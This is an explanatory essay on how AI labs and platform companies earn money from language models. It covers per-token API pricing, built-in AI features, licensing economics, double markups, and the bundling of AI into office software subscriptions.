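# Selling AI Models or Building Them into Products: How Platform Companies and Frontier Labs Compete

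## Two ways to earn money from a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer to a question, a translation, a summary, or working code. Training one is expensive, but its owner can then run it for anyone, as often as computing capacity allows. A company with a strong model can earn money from it in two broad ways. It can charge others to use the model, or it can build the model into a product it already sells without charging extra.

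Companies that own language models differ in what else they have to sell. A *frontier lab* is a company whose main business is developing the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A *platform company* has a large existing business and user base to which it can add AI. Google has search, Microsoft has office software, Amazon has shopping and cloud computing, Apple has phones, and Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The labs earn their money by charging for models and for products that contain them. The platform companies were making large profits long before chatbots, so they can earn money from AI by improving their existing businesses as well as by starting new ones.

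### One request by two routes

A user who has been away for a day might ask for a summary of a thread where a couple of hundred messages have piled up.

Suppose the user has installed an app from a start-up that has no model of its own. The start-up buys *model access*, the right to send requests to another company's model. It sends them through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program use another company's service. When the user taps the button, the start-up's server sends the thread to a lab's API with an instruction to summarise it. The lab's computers run the model on that text, which engineers call *inference*, and return the summary with a count of the tokens involved. A *token* is a piece of text, often part of a word, and labs measure and bill use in tokens. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, and a long thread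 might be about the same length.

OpenAI tells customers to calculate the price of a request by multiplying the input tokens by the input rate and the output tokens by the output rate, then adding the two. Cached input, meaning text that the lab's computers have recently processed and kept ready, is charged at a lower rate. For requests of this size, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model. A thread of 2,500 tokens and a summary of 150 would then cost the start-up about three hundredths of a cent. OpenAI charges the same rates for its own cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna. At the top of the range, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, the same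 summary would cost 2.6 cents, eighty times as much.

A heavy user who summarises twenty threads a day costs the start-up about 20 cents a month on Haiku and $15.60 on Fable. If it charges $5 a month, it makes money on that user with Haiku and loses money with Fable. Real bills can be higher, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. De Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026) explain in *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* that Meta bills this reasoning as output. They also show how easily a customer can switch sellers. Meta's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can move an app written for OpenAI to Meta by changing a web address, a key and the model name.

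Now suppose the thread is in WhatsApp, and the user asks WhatsApp itself to summarize it. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) introduced a feature that does this with Meta AI, its parent company's assistant. The feature is optional and off by default, and the announcement mentions no price. No start-up or outside lab is involved. This is *built-in AI*, a model used inside an existing product with no separate charge for the model.

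Meta still has to pay for the chips and electricity, and every extra summary adds to its costs without adding a sale. If 100 million people each asked for one such summary a day, the tokens would come to about $12 million a year at Haiku's list price, a small sum for a company of Meta's size. At Fable's list price, they would come to about $950 million. Meta's own cost may be well below either figure, but the difference partly explains why free features tend to run on small models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced the model that now powers Meta AI, describes it as "small and fast by design".

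Users do not pay for message summaries, so Meta must earn its return in another way. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases Muse Spark model, aims to get back into LLM race* (2026), Meta was then earning money from its AI through "better experiences and advertising". Message summaries can support advertising only indirectly. Meta (2025) designed the system so that neither it nor WhatsApp can access the messages, so it cannot target advertisements using what people write in them. Any gain must come from people using WhatsApp more or being less inclined to leave it.

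### Whose model, whose computers, who pays

Each route combines three separate decisions: whose model answers the request, whose computers run it, and who pays. In the start-up's app, a lab's model runs on the lab's computers and the user pays. In WhatsApp, Meta supplies the model and the computers and doesn't charge the user. Companies combine these choices in many other ways.

A company can own a product without owning the model inside it, as Apple does. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, a mid-2025 survey of the five largest technology companies, credited Apple with basic models that run on its devices but listed its position in leading models as "None". Apple now builds on Google's models, but it still controls the phone, its price and the relationship with the customer.

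A company *hosts* a model when it runs the model on its own computers, for itself or for customers. The model may be its own or another company's. A business can get Claude from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the arrangements vary. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon operates the service and sends the invoice, so it is reselling Anthropic's model. On Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud division), Anthropic operates the service and meters the use, and Amazon is closer to a billing agent. Anthropic converts the charge into units of one cent each, which appear as a single line on the customer's Amazon bill. The two arrangements look much alike to the customer's accounts department.

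These arrangements change quickly. In mid-2025 Stratechery described Microsoft's cloud, Azure, as the only place besides OpenAI to buy access to OpenAI's models, and urged Microsoft to make that advantage permanent. By late 2026 the price-comparison site CloudPrice also listed GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock, starting at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's own price.

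Some owners release models with *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download the parameters that training produced and run the model. Fortune (2026) notes that users of Meta's earlier open models could also modify them as they wished. Meta released an open version of Muse Spark on October 15, 2026, and ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows five hosting firms selling access to it a day later. The firms, BaseTen, Fireworks, Modal, Nebius and Together, had no part in developing the model. All five charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, the same rates Meta charged when it launched its own paid service in July.

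A company can charge some users of a model family and not others. People who use Muse Spark through Meta AI in WhatsApp or Instagram pay nothing, while developers who call it through the API pay by the token. Meta's *Models*, a guide for those developers, also describes a heavily discounted tier for customers who let Meta train future models on their requests and the replies.

The phrase "selling AI" is therefore ambiguous. When a bank calls Claude through Google Cloud, Google earns money from AI while a competitor supplies the model. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built software to search public documents for links between organisations. Starting from 36 model developers, the search reached about 9,700 organisations. They treat these as a network because a single firm often fills several roles. A cloud provider, for example, may also train models and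 distribute applications, so it can supply another company in one deal and depend on it in the next. Their map leaves out private deals, so the real network is presumably denser.

### Seven companies in late 2026

What a company wants from a model depends largely on where its profit already comes from. Stratechery judged in 2025 that AI would help the core business of most of the five companies. It would make Apple's devices more useful, let Meta tailor content and advertisements more closely, and increase use of the clouds that Microsoft and Amazon rent out. Google was the exception, because people who ask a chatbot their questions may stop using a search engine.

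| Company | Main source of profit (for the labs, of revenue) | Own models | Sells model access? | Where its products contain AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search advertising, with a fast-growing cloud business | Gemini | Yes: Gemini, and rivals' models such as Claude | Search, the Gemini app, Android |
| Microsoft | Office software, Windows, the Azure cloud | Yes; replacing some models it buys | Yes: OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud | Microsoft 365, Windows, GitHub |
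| Amazon | Cloud computing (AWS) | Yes, though it has leaned on Anthropic | Yes: Claude, OpenAI's models and others through Bedrock | Alexa, shopping |
| Apple | Devices | Small models on the device; builds on Google's | No | iPhone, iPad, Mac |
| Meta | Advertising | Muse | Yes, since July 2026 | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads, smart glasses |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions, model access | GPT-6 | Yes: directly and through Microsoft and Amazon | ChatGPT |
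| Anthropic | Model access, Claude subscriptions | Claude | Yes: directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Claude apps, Claude Code |

Six of the seven companies sell access to models, and all seven build models into their own products. The labs' products compete with those of their customers. The companies differ in how much they emphasize each business, and that emphasis changes over time.

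Google has gone furthest in doing both. Its parent company, Alphabet, still gets half of its revenue from search and related advertising, which brought in $63.35 billion of $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credited AI-written answers in search, which carry no separate charge, with drawing people in. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that customers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, 40% more than three months earlier. Google Cloud's operating income, which includes what Google earns from model access, tripled in a year to $11.12 billion, rising from roughly 12% to 27% of Alphabet's operating income. That figure also includes storage, ordinary computing and office software, so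 it overstates what Google makes from models alone, but the upward trend is clear enough.

A company that both sells its models and builds them into products has to decide who gets its best model, and how soon. Meta announced Muse Spark in April 2026 as "purpose-built for Meta's products". It put the model into its own assistant immediately but offered a private preview only to selected partners, and other developers had to wait three months. Fortune pointed out that this made Muse Spark more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which anyone with a credit card could use.

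Some restrictions of this kind seem to be precautions against misuse rather than ways to protect a product. 黄 (2026) explains in *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* that when Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, it first gave access to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks, with ordinary users and developers to follow. Google had already set the API price at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI also requires customers to get its approval before using its specialised cybersecurity service, although it depends on selling access for its income. Meta's three-month restriction is harder to explain as a precaution, because Meta was releasing the model to users of its own apps in the meantime.

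Why would a platform company that has already paid to train a strong model give up some or all of the revenue from selling it to outsiders, and keep it for products whose users don't pay for it? And how does that choice affect others who sell to the same customers, including companies that depend on selling models? The start-up with the summarising app would feel the effect early. If WhatsApp summarises threads for free, some of the start-up's subscribers will cancel, and the lab that supplies its model will sell fewer tokens even though the start-up is still a customer.

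## When using a model pays more than licensing it

The owner of a technology can *license* it, letting other firms use it for a fee, or keep it for its own products. Selling model access through an API is a form of licensing, since customers use the model while the owner keeps the model itself. Owners of chemical processes, medical scanners and chip designs faced a similar choice long before anyone sold access to a language model, and the better option depended largely on what else the owner could sell.

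### Who collects the gain from an invention

EMI, a British records, film and electronics company, introduced the CAT scanner to American hospitals in 1973. It was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays, but within eight years EMI had left the business. The scanner was far more complicated than hospitals' existing equipment, and hospitals needed training, support and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and provided those services. Patents gave EMI only limited protection, and both firms brought out competing scanners. Technicare had passed EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the 1979 Nobel Prize for the invention, and that year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

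In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece used EMI's failure to explain who profits from inventions. EMI lacked what he calls *complementary assets*, the manufacturing, distribution, marketing and service that a firm needs to turn an invention into sales. Some of these are generic, meaning they would serve almost any product and are easy to rent. A running-shoe factory is generic apart from the moulds for the soles. Others are specialised to the invention, and a newcomer can't easily get them by contract, because the firm that builds them is making a risky investment it can't reverse.

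In Teece's account, who profits depends on how scarce these assets are and how easily others can copy the invention. If copying is hard and the assets are generic, the inventor can rely on licensing fees, as Universal Oil Products did with oil-refining processes. If copying is easy and the assets are scarce, most of the profit goes to whoever holds the assets. A firm with an airtight monopoly over them could conceivably take all of it, though Teece thinks such monopolies are rare. Licensing to such a firm is also risky for the inventor, because a partner that learns to imitate the technology can then compete from a stronger position. Labs run a similar risk when they supply a company large enough to train its own models, as Microsoft's replacement of some bought models suggests.

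For a language model, the complementary assets include the people who already open WhatsApp or Google Search every day. A start-up with an equally good summariser has to persuade those people to install another app, while Meta only has to add a button to WhatsApp. Any gain goes to Meta's advertising business, and Meta doesn't have to share it.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's scheme to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models* and concluded that patents do little to protect a model, partly because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Labs can keep trained parameters secret and rely on craft knowledge that engineers seldom write down, but engineers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. The economists therefore expect complementary assets to decide the outcome, with a few large firms controlling the leading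 models and newcomers building applications on top of them. Their list of these assets starts with computing power and includes training data that isn't public. Their own evidence leaves some room for doubt. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, about a year after its release, so a newcomer with a good enough product can sometimes build an audience.

### The fee against the profit it costs

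Teece's account shows how a platform company can profit from a model without selling it. It doesn't explain why such a company would refuse to sell the model as well, since one model can serve the company's own users and a customer's users at once.

Arora and Fosfuri (2003), in *Licensing the market for technology*, reduced the owner's decision to two effects, which they had derived in a 1999 working paper of the same title. The *revenue effect* is the fee income from a licence. *Rent dissipation* is the profit the owner loses in its own product market because the licensee now competes there with better technology. ("Rent" is economists' term for profit above what full competition would allow.) The owner gains from licensing only if the fees exceed the lost profit.

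Suppose a platform company makes $60 billion a year in profit from one product, and could make another $1 billion, after computing costs, by selling its model to companies with rival products. Selling pays only if the improved rivals take less than about 1.7% of the product's profit. If they take 1%, the platform loses $600 million and is still $400 million ahead. If they take 3%, it loses $1.8 billion and is $800 million worse off. A lab with an identical model but no such product makes the same $1 billion and loses nothing, so it can be right to sell even when the platform is right not to.

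This calculation applies only to buyers that compete with the model's owner. A bank that uses Gemini to sort its mail takes no advertising away from Google, so Google loses nothing by selling to it. The argument therefore explains why a platform might refuse particular customers, or hold back a model for a few months, better than it explains why a platform would refuse to sell at all.

Companies may also refuse licensing deals that would be profitable. *Managing Licensing in a Market for Technology* (Arora, Fosfuri and Roende) compares firms that leave licensing to the business unit using the technology with firms that decide centrally. The unit knows more about possible deals, but its rewards depend mainly on the profit from its products, so it passes up some profitable ones. The same could happen at a platform company if the people who run the search engine are judged on search profit and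 someone else would get the credit for API sales.

Rent dissipation has been studied more in theory than with data. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden* found that companies that licensed out valuable technology grew their own market share more slowly, and that they asked for stronger payment terms to compensate. This is what we would expect from Arora and Fosfuri's account. But the causation could run the other way, since a firm whose products are already stalling has more reason to seek licensing fees.

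### When rivals can buy an equal model elsewhere

The calculation above assumed that rivals would get no help without the platform's model. By late 2026 they can choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and many sellers of open models. The relevant loss from licensing is therefore the extra profit that rivals take by using the platform's model instead of the next best one.

In the example, rivals with the platform's model take 3% of its product profit, or $1.8 billion. If they can buy an equal model from a lab, they take that 3% whether or not the platform sells to them, so refusing only loses the platform its fee. If the best alternative is slightly worse and would let them take 2.5%, selling costs the platform only the other 0.5%, or $300 million, against $1 billion in fees. These alternatives also lower the fee, because a buyer with several sellers can bargain, but even a small fee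 is better than none when refusing would not save any product profit. By this reasoning, it makes sense for Google to supply models to Apple, whose phones compete with phones running Google's Android, since Apple could have gone to a lab instead.

Arora and Fosfuri's paper centres on a further consequence of competition between owners. Suppose nobody subscribes to an app at $100 a month and each $1 off the price brings in one more subscriber, so the price is P = 100 − Q for Q subscribers. Serving each subscriber costs $20 a month. Firms with equally good technology sell identical apps, each firm chooses how many subscriptions to sell, and the price adjusts. A single firm then earns a profit of $1,600 a month, while two firms earn $711 each, three earn $400 each and four earn $256 each. Suppose also that an owner that licenses its technology to a new firm collects that firm's whole profit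 as a fixed fee.

A sole owner with no competitors would go from $1,600 to twice $711, or $1,422, by licensing one firm, so it refuses. Now let two firms own equally good technologies, and let each license at most one newcomer. One owner's income then depends on what both do:

| | The other owner doesn't license | The other owner licenses |
|---|---|---|
| This owner doesn't license | $711 | $400 |
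| This owner licenses | $800 | $512 |

Each owner earns more by licensing its model, whatever the other owner does. Both therefore license and earn $512 each, although they would earn $711 each if neither did. Licensing is more profitable for each owner because it collects the whole fee from its licensee, while the other owner bears part of the loss when that licensee takes customers from every firm in the market. Subscribers gain because the price falls from about $47 with two firms to $36 with four.

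Arora and Fosfuri proved more generally that when the owners start out alike, the possibility of licensing lowers each one's profit. The costs of negotiating a deal and teaching the licensee to use the technology limit how many licences the owners sell. Without such costs, the two owners in the example would keep selling licences indefinitely, because whenever they had sold the same number, each would gain by selling one more. Arora and Fosfuri also found cases with two stable outcomes, one in which nobody licenses and another in which everyone does. An industry could stay in the first until one owner began to sell licences, and then move to the second.

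Model owners might try to avoid this outcome by agreeing to limit licensing, though such an agreement would raise obvious antitrust problems. Before the Second World War, the leading European chemical companies restricted their licensing to protect their market shares and keep prices up. Large chemical producers later did the opposite and licensed processes to firms that would compete with them.

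In the chemical industry, firms without production facilities, like research labs, license more because they have little product profit to lose. Large producers tend to license more in sectors where such firms are present. Arora and Fosfuri also derived this result in a market with two technology owners, where replacing one of the producers with a research lab leads the other to sell more licences. The lab would license freely anyway, so the producer protects less by holding back. By the same logic, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell to anyone, Google and Meta have more reason to sell too. The parallel weakened once both labs had popular apps of their own, because they now have product profits to protect.

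They also showed that owners license less when their products differ more from one another. In chemicals, licensing is common in bulk products such as petrochemicals and rarer in pharmaceuticals. This finding applies less well to AI models because they assume that a licensee makes the same variety of product as its licensor and so competes with it most closely. A legal research tool that runs on Claude can be very different from Claude, and may compete mostly with other legal research tools.

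An owner could also collect the licensing fee and then hold its rivals back by giving them slower or more limited service. However, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic analysis of API sellers that also have their own apps, notes that this is less profitable where customers can cheaply switch suppliers.

### The double markup

In Arora and Fosfuri's model, licensors charge a fixed sum up front. Labs mostly charge by the token, and charging for each unit of use creates a different problem, double marginalization. Spengler (1950) was among the first to describe it, in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*. In *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, Kwoka and Slade (2020) explain the reasoning and then ask how often it applies.

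Suppose one company owns both the model and the only app in the same market, where P = 100 − Q and the serving cost is $20. Because demand is linear, the best price is $60, halfway between the cost and the $100 at which nobody buys. The company sells 40 subscriptions and earns $40 on each, or $1,600 in total.

If that company is split in two, a lab owns the model and pays the serving cost, while a separate company owns the app and pays the lab for each subscriber. The app company applies the same halfway rule, but its cost is now whatever the lab charges. Each $1 that the lab adds to its charge raises the app's price by 50 cents and loses half a subscriber, and the lab's most profitable charge is $60. The app company then charges users $80 and sells 20 subscriptions. The lab earns $800 and the app company $400. Together they make $1,200, a quarter less than the single company did, and users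 pay a third more. Economists call this a *double markup*, because each firm adds a margin without counting the harm that a higher price does to the other.

The example makes a strong case for owning both the model and the app, but Kwoka and Slade think that competition authorities have accepted such cases too readily. Their most practical objection is that a contract can remove the second markup without a merger. If the lab supplies access at its cost of $20 and takes a fixed fee, the app company will choose the efficient price of $60. Any fee between $800 and $1,200 would leave both firms better off. They also point out that a merger saves nothing if competition has already pushed the suppliers' price down to their cost. The third row of this table shows how quickly the saving shrinks as that price approaches cost.

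| Arrangement | Lab's charge per subscriber | Price to users | Lab's profit | App company's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns both | none | $60 | – | – | $1,600 |
| Two companies, one lab with no competitors | $60 | $80 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Two companies, competition holds the lab to $30 | $30 | $65 | $350 | $1,225 | $1,575 |
| Access at cost, plus a fixed fee of $1,000 | $20 | $60 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,600 |

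The textbook case also assumes that the app company must buy a fixed amount of the input for each sale. Kwoka and Slade give the example of a manufacturer that uses more aluminium or plastic when steel is expensive. An app company can similarly shorten its prompts, send easy requests to a cheaper model, or reuse stored answers to repeated questions. The more it can do this, the less the lab's markup distorts its price, and the smaller the gain from a merger.

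If a platform company could sell its computing capacity to outside customers at a good margin, each request from its own app to its own model costs it that margin as well as the electricity. Kwoka and Slade describe this as an opportunity cost that reduces the benefit of combining the two businesses. It matters most to a company that is short of chips.

Buying an app has a less certain effect on prices when the app offers several suppliers' models, as many coding tools do. Kwoka and Slade report a result by the economist Michael Salinger about a soft-drink bottler that handles both Coca-Cola and Dr Pepper. If Coca-Cola buys the bottler, the bottler no longer pays a markup on Coke, but Coca-Cola can now raise the price of Dr Pepper to push drinkers towards Coke. The prices of both drinks may rise. A lab that bought a coding tool could likewise raise the price of rival models in the tool to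 push users towards its own.

Even one markup can matter when the final price is zero. Suppose a message-summary feature would bring a platform 15 cents a month per user in extra advertising and cost 10 cents to run. With its own model, the platform gains 5 cents per user and launches the feature. If it had to buy access at 20 cents, it would lose 5 cents per user and wouldn't launch it. Avoiding the markup is worth most in free features, where a few cents per user can determine whether the feature is viable and a large number of users makes up for the thin margin. However, the platform has to pay to train its own model, a cost that a buyer of model access avoids.

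### Learning one model and missing a better one

Combining the model and the app can also lock a company into the wrong model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents an economic model of both that risk and the gain from removing the lab's fee.

Their set-up has two periods. In the first, a single lab sells access to an app company. The lab sets a high or low licence fee per unit of use and decides how *open* to be, which covers everything from documentation and tools to downloadable parameters. The app company then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model to its product. More effort makes a better app, which people use more. In the second period, another lab arrives with a rival model at the low fee, and the app company picks whichever model earns it more.

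Openness makes adaptation cheaper. For an app of quality Q, adapting the first lab's model in the first period costs cQ²/(1 + η), where η measures openness and c is a constant. But openness also helps the rival lab, because the app company can reuse published tools and configurations when it switches. The app company's staff also learn how the first model behaves and where it fails, which makes the same lab's next model cheaper to adapt but not the rival's. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this learning k. When both labs offer the same terms in the second period, the app company stays with the first lab only if k times the app's first-period quality is at least the first lab's first-period openness.

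The lab has three sensible plans, given here with Xu and colleagues' names for them. If learning is weak, the lab charges the high fee, opens up fully and accepts that the customer will leave (*Harvest*). If learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that switching stays expensive (*Defend*). If learning is stronger still, it may cut its fee to encourage more use, because the experience customers build up will keep them (*Dominate*). A low API price can therefore be an investment in later sales.

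If the lab and the app company merge, the app side no longer pays the lab a fee. It keeps all the revenue from each extra use, so it puts more effort into adaptation. In the main version of the analysis, the merged firm must also use its own model in both periods. Its app can't switch to another model, so the firm chooses full openness.

Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, a maximum openness of 1.5 and c equal to 1. The table below shows the results of their formulas for those values. At every strength of learning shown, a separate lab would choose Harvest, so the figures for separate firms do not change. Total welfare is the sum of the other two columns and the rival lab's profit.

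| | Joint profit of lab and app company | Users' gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 43.4 | 103.8 | 154.2 |
| Merged, weak learning (k = 0.05) | 36.1 | 53.2 | 89.3 |
| Merged, moderate learning (k = 0.15) | 45.9 | 92.8 | 138.7 |
| Merged, stronger learning (k = 0.18) | 48.8 | 107.7 | 156.6 |

With weak learning, the merger hurts everyone. The merged firm's app is better in the first period, with a quality of 6.3 against 3.1 for separate firms. In the second period, a separate app company would switch to the rival's model, reuse everything the first lab had published, and reach a quality of 14.1. The merged firm has to stay with its own model and reaches 8.2. With stronger learning, the merged firm nearly makes up that difference from experience, so its first-period gain outweighs the remaining loss. With intermediate learning, the two firms would gain from merging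 while their users lost, which should interest a competition authority.

Xu and colleagues leave out the most obvious reason to regret such a tie, which is that the platform's own model may fall behind in quality. They assume that the competing models are equally capable and differ only in price and in the cost of adapting them. If the platform's model did fall behind, the platform would lose more from weak learning than in their figures. They also don't estimate k from data, but they suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much work each team needs to adapt that model and a new one to a fresh task.

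Meta's OpenAI-compatible API makes some of the work of switching easy. But a team may still need weeks to rework prompts and tests tuned to one model, and k is closer to a measure of that work. When Xu and colleagues let part of the experience gained with one lab's model carry over to a rival's, the first lab had a harder time keeping its customer.

Platform companies seldom commit to their own models as fully as the merged firm does in the main analysis. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud while it develops its own. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let the merged firm use the rival's model for some of its operations. The firm did so wherever it was more profitable, and users were better off than when the firm had to use its own model for everything. But when learning became strong enough, the firm moved all its work to its own model. That switch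 could reduce total welfare, because the firm ignored the losses to its users and the rival lab.

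## How built-in AI earns money without a price of its own

A platform company has to recover the cost of built-in AI from something else it sells. Sellers of office software can recover it through subscriptions, Google and Meta through advertising, and Apple and Amazon through devices and memberships. A company may also add AI only to keep its users, without expecting extra revenue.

### Subscriptions

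An office suite is a bundle, a set of products sold at one price. Bakos and Brynjolfsson explained why bundles suit software so well in their 1999 paper *Bundling Information Goods*. Suppose customers value a spreadsheet at anywhere from $0 to $10 a month, with every amount equally likely, and value a slide program the same way, independently of the spreadsheet. Extra copies cost nothing. If the seller prices the programs separately, the best price is $5 each, half the customers buy each program, and the seller earns an average of $5 per customer. If it sells only the pair, the best price is $8.16, two thirds of customers buy, and it earns an average of $5.44 per customer.

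The pair does better because few people value both programs highly or value both at nothing. Most customers' totals fall near the middle, so one price suits more of them. With hundreds of programs, the totals are so close together that the seller can charge slightly less than the average total and sell to nearly everyone. Its profit then approaches $5 per program per customer, twice what separate sales bring, and customers keep almost none of the gain.

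All this assumes that copies cost almost nothing to supply. In the same example, bundling two programs becomes less profitable than selling them separately once each costs about $1.40 to supply. For a very large bundle, the limit is about $4.10 per program. The limit is far lower for programs that few people want. If 99 customers in 100 place no value on each program and the rest value it at up to $10, a cost of four cents per program is enough to make the large bundle less profitable than separate sales.

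This theory doesn't fit AI perfectly. In Bakos and Brynjolfsson's model, the seller pays a cost for every buyer, whereas a subscriber who never uses the AI costs the seller nothing. But extra requests are free to users on a flat-price plan, so they also send requests that are worth less to them than the computing costs the seller. Someone who would pay one cent for a summary will still ask for one that costs the seller 2.6 cents.

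In a simple example, a seller has two customers. User A values an office suite at $20 a month and its AI at $4, while User B values them at $12 each. Serving AI costs c dollars a month per user. If the seller puts everything in one plan at $24, both users buy it and the seller earns 48 − 2c. If it offers a plain plan at $20 and an AI plan at $24, A takes the plain plan, B takes the AI plan, and the seller earns 44 − c. The single plan earns more when c is less than 4.

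| Monthly cost of serving AI to one user | One plan with AI, $24 | Plain plan at $20, AI plan at $24 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $46 | $43 |
| $4 | $40 | $40 |
| $8 | $32 | $36 |

AI belongs in everyone's plan if serving A, the less interested user, costs less than the $4 A would pay for it, and in a more expensive plan if it costs more. The cost of serving B doesn't affect the choice because B gets AI either way. A seller can therefore keep AI in the ordinary plan by capping how much each person may use. The cap also has to make the ordinary plan less attractive to B, because if the $20 plan included the full AI, B would buy it and the seller would lose $4.

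Google has sold AI both as an add-on to Workspace, its office tools, which include Gmail and Docs, and as part of the Workspace subscription. Until January 2025, the Business Standard plan cost $12 per user a month, and Gemini cost another $20. Dischler (2025), in *Google Workspace enables the future of AI-powered work for every business*, announced that the plan would include Gemini and cost $14. 9to5Google's *Google fully details 2025 Workspace price increase* lists similar rises on the neighbouring plans, from $6 to $7 and from $18 to $22.

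Charging every user $2 more brings in as much as charging one user in ten $20. Dischler wrote that more than 100,000 customers had taken up generative AI in the previous year, out of more than 10 million businesses that Workspace had served, or about 1%. The share of users may have been several times higher than the share of businesses, because large businesses were probably more likely to buy. Unless it reached about 10%, the flat rise brought in more money.

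At the list price of a small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5, $2 a month pays for about 6,000 summaries of a long thread, but at the price of the top models it pays for only 77. Video and long research tasks use much more computing, and Google limited how much of this use it includes. Google (2026) kept standard use in most plans at no extra charge, but from March 2026 required a paid add-on, AI Expanded Access, for heavier use of image generation, video and its most capable models. In Google's later table of limits, the cheapest plan has no audio summaries of PDF files, the middle plans allow 20 a day and the add-on allows 40. In fourteen months, Google had moved from selling AI as an add-on, to including it in one bundle, to offering a menu of options. Bakos and Brynjolfsson recommend a menu when groups of customers differ consistently in what they will pay. Google later stopped selling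 the most expensive add-on, AI Ultra Access.

Microsoft started by charging separately for its built-in AI. Since November 2023 it has sold Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, for $30 a month per user on top of the office suite. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, an analysis for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, put the number of paid business seats for Copilot at 30 million in July 2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. That was about 7% of the office suite's more than 450 million seats. Foley adds that many customers get discounts of 20 to 40%.

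At full price, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $900 million a month. Raising the price of all 450 million seats by $2, as Google did, would bring in the same amount, but Microsoft would have to give the full assistant to fifteen times as many people. A quarter earlier, when Copilot had 20 million seats, the $2 increase would have brought in 50% more than Copilot at full price. The case for a separate plan therefore depends heavily on serving costs and on whether the number of Copilot seats keeps growing.

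Microsoft charges for built-in AI partly through higher prices on existing plans and partly through a more expensive plan. It gave all business subscribers basic AI, called Copilot Chat, and Microsoft (2025) announced higher prices for its suites from July 2026 alongside more AI and security features. The E5 plan for large companies went from $57 to $60, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft also introduced E7, a $99 plan that combines E5 and Copilot with tools for managing AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Directions on Microsoft expected E7 to appeal mainly to heavy users of AI, but it had sold millions of seats by October.

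Microsoft also learned from the free version what to leave out of the cheaper plan. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Is Removing Copilot Chat From Office Apps for Its Enterprise Customers* reports that Microsoft put Copilot Chat inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for 450 million users, then six months later announced its removal for customers with more than 2,000 users unless they bought the $30 licence. Barry's *Microsoft Pulls Free Copilot. Here's What Happens Next* reports that smaller customers kept it, with slower service at busy times and prompts to upgrade. Microsoft first set the change for 15 April 2026, and the title of Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Changes on May 16, 2026* (2026) gives the later date. The notice that Imperial College London's *Copilot Chat Changes* (2026) passed on to staff gave the reason as "to ensure a high-quality experience" for people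 with paid licences. That fits a shortage of computing capacity and, equally well, a worry that the free version was good enough to keep people from paying.

Microsoft added usage-based charges because of agents. An agent may read months of email and produce several documents in one task, so two people with the same licence can cost Microsoft very different amounts. Millward (2026) explains in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* that from November 2026, the small-business licence still covers everyday work such as summarising a document, while agents use credits at one cent each. A weekly status update compiled from a few sources takes up to 300 credits, or $3, and a briefing paper with a spreadsheet and slides takes up to 700. Ten status updates at that $3 maximum would cost as much as a month of the $30 licence. Customers pay nothing for credits until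 an administrator sets a spending policy.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson saw the same division in cable television, where a monthly fee covered hundreds of films but a prize fight cost extra. They attributed the extra charge to a few viewers who would pay a great deal for the fight. Sellers of AI agents have a second reason to charge separately, because each task also costs them money.

In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the IT department typically pays for subscriptions while the business units that benefit pay for credits, so metered pricing can draw on budgets that the IT department doesn't control. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected customers to adopt metered use more slowly outside programming.

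Microsoft's results suggest that serving costs matter. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that heavier Copilot use had slightly lowered the gross margin of the division that includes Office. Growing use of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, had also lowered margins, but they improved after Microsoft switched that product to usage-based prices in June. The Office division's operating margin still rose, to 58%.

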